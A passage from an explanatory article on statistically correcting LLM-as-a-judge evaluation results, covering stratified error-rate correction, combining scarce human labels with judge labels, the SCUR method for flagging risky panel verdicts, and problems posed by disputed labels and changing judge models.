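With pooled rates, the corrected failure rate is (16.4 − 7.5) / (70 − 7.5) = 14.2%. Correcting each stratum separately gives (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 4% for short conversations and (24.4 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 36% for long ones. The average of the two is 20%, the same as the old model's failure rate, so anyone using the pooled correction would wrongly conclude that the new model fails less often. More of the failures are now in long conversations, where the judge misses half of them. Pooled rates would have given the right total for the old model because they were measured on its own answers.

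Correcting by stratum requires enough labels in each stratum. For long conversations, the formula divides by 0.40, which makes any error in the observed rate 2.5 times as large. If the evaluator had measured the TPR for these conversations as 55% instead of 50%, the corrected rate would have been 32% instead of 36%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) vary with both the subject and the model being graded. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to MMLU-Pro questions. In mathematics, the difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology, the difference was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's. The 95% interval for 0.09 included zero, so the judge may have been no better than chance on those answers, and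 no formula can correct scores from a judge that is no better than chance. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' biology scores gave a confident but wrong result, in which the more accurate model appeared less accurate.

Evaluators still use a single pair of accuracy rates for large collections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and lists as a limitation the assumption that they are constant.

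Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for when human labels are scarce. It combines a small set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled with a large set that only the judge has labelled. It then finds the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the observed labels most likely, by maximising

n₁₁ log(θ TPR) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − TPR)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ) FPR) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − FPR)) + m₁ log r + m₀ log(1 − r)

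The first four counts come from the small set. For example, n₁₀ is the number of failures that the judge missed. In the large set, the judge flagged m₁ answers and cleared m₀, and the predicted flag rate is r = θ TPR + (1 − θ) FPR. The method restricts TPR and FPR to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This keeps a few unusual labels from pushing the estimate far off, but it introduces some bias if the ranges are wrong.

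The stratified version divides answers into equal-sized bands by the judge's confidence, estimates a failure rate for each band and averages the rates. In two tests, on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the basic version lowered the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with other methods. The stratified version lowered it by up to about 23% and 30%, respectively. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

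With more human labels, a simpler method may be almost as good. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) split answers into ten bands by the judge's score, had people label a proportionate random sample from each band, and used only the human labels to estimate quality. When a quarter of the answers were labelled, adding the best correction based on the judge's scores reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They also found that taking fewer labels from bands where the judge is confident can make the estimate less accurate, because people's verdicts sometimes vary widely in those bands.

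### Deciding which verdicts to accept

A corrected failure rate describes a whole collection and doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank individual verdicts by risk when a panel of judges votes between two options. Their method, SCUR, first fits a statistical model of how the judges tend to vote, without using any correct answers. It then measures up to three warning signs for each verdict:

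- The panel's overall preference is close to even.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their stated probabilities differ from what the other judges' votes would predict.
- The preference changes when the two answers swap places or the wording of the criterion changes.

SCUR converts each sign to a percentile z between 0 and 1, by comparison with other verdicts, and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

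For one request, three of five judges chose the wrong answer. The percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754 give a risk of 0.794, so a developer might have a person review that verdict.

Ba and colleagues tested this on five collections, with five ways of combining votes. On average, keeping only the 80% of verdicts with the lowest risk raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, and keeping the lowest-risk 50% raised it by 12.2 points. The table gives the error rates for simple majority votes. "Panel average" means keeping the verdicts where the judges' average probability was furthest from 50%.

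| Collection | Test items | Error, all verdicts | Error, safest half by panel average | Error, safest half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3,465 | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 4,000 | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 5,617 | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 83 | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 40 | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

Across the five collections in the table, keeping the safest half of the verdicts lowers the error rate by an average of 12.3 points with SCUR and 9.6 points with the panel average. SCUR may be most useful when the judges agree with each other. Among verdicts where exactly the same judges had voted the same way, SCUR ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the panel average.

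Ba and colleagues held out 20% of the items in each collection for testing and repeated the random split five times. The test items came from the same collections as the items used to fit the method, and the same judges voted on them, so the study doesn't test SCUR on a new kind of request or a new judge. It also ranked the test items against each other, so the results don't show how well a fixed risk threshold would work on later cases. They also don't show whether the gains extend to the kinds of request on which a panel is weakest, where abstention often fails to help.

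### Open-ended inputs, disputed labels and changing judges

A language model used as a judge may have to grade answers to almost any request, so its types of input are harder to list than a hospital's scanners. RewardBench 2 divides requests into six categories, but a new use may fit none of them. Shen and colleagues group them by the judge's confidence, which works for any request but cannot separate confident mistakes from confident correct verdicts. An evaluator therefore still needs people to label a sample of requests from the intended use and look for new kinds of failure.

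The labels are often less certain than a medical diagnosis. Yang and colleagues compared judges with human annotators on two of their collections, using kappa to measure agreement. On PandaLM, kappa was 0.92 for the humans and 0.75 for the best judge. On Judge's Verdict, a set of technical questions, kappa was 0.56 for the humans and 0.62 for the best judge. When people disagree as much as they did on Judge's Verdict, some of a judge's apparent errors are differences of opinion, and the labels can't show whether a new judge is better.

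The judge can also change more often than a medical device. Usami and colleagues consider a judge new if its model, its prompt or the software that reads its verdicts changes. On the same 102 requests with the same strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the preferred answer 58.8% of the time, Qwen3.6-35B 79.4% and Qwen3.8 89.7%. Another model, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in extra formatting that the software couldn't read. But Yang and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model. When a judge runs on another company's servers, its users may not know it has changed.

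A developer can test a new judge on stored answers that people have already labeled, much as a hospital can test an updated classifier on stored images. But if the model being graded changes, people also need to label some of the new model's answers, because the judge's error rates may differ between models, as they did in Fiedler's biology results.
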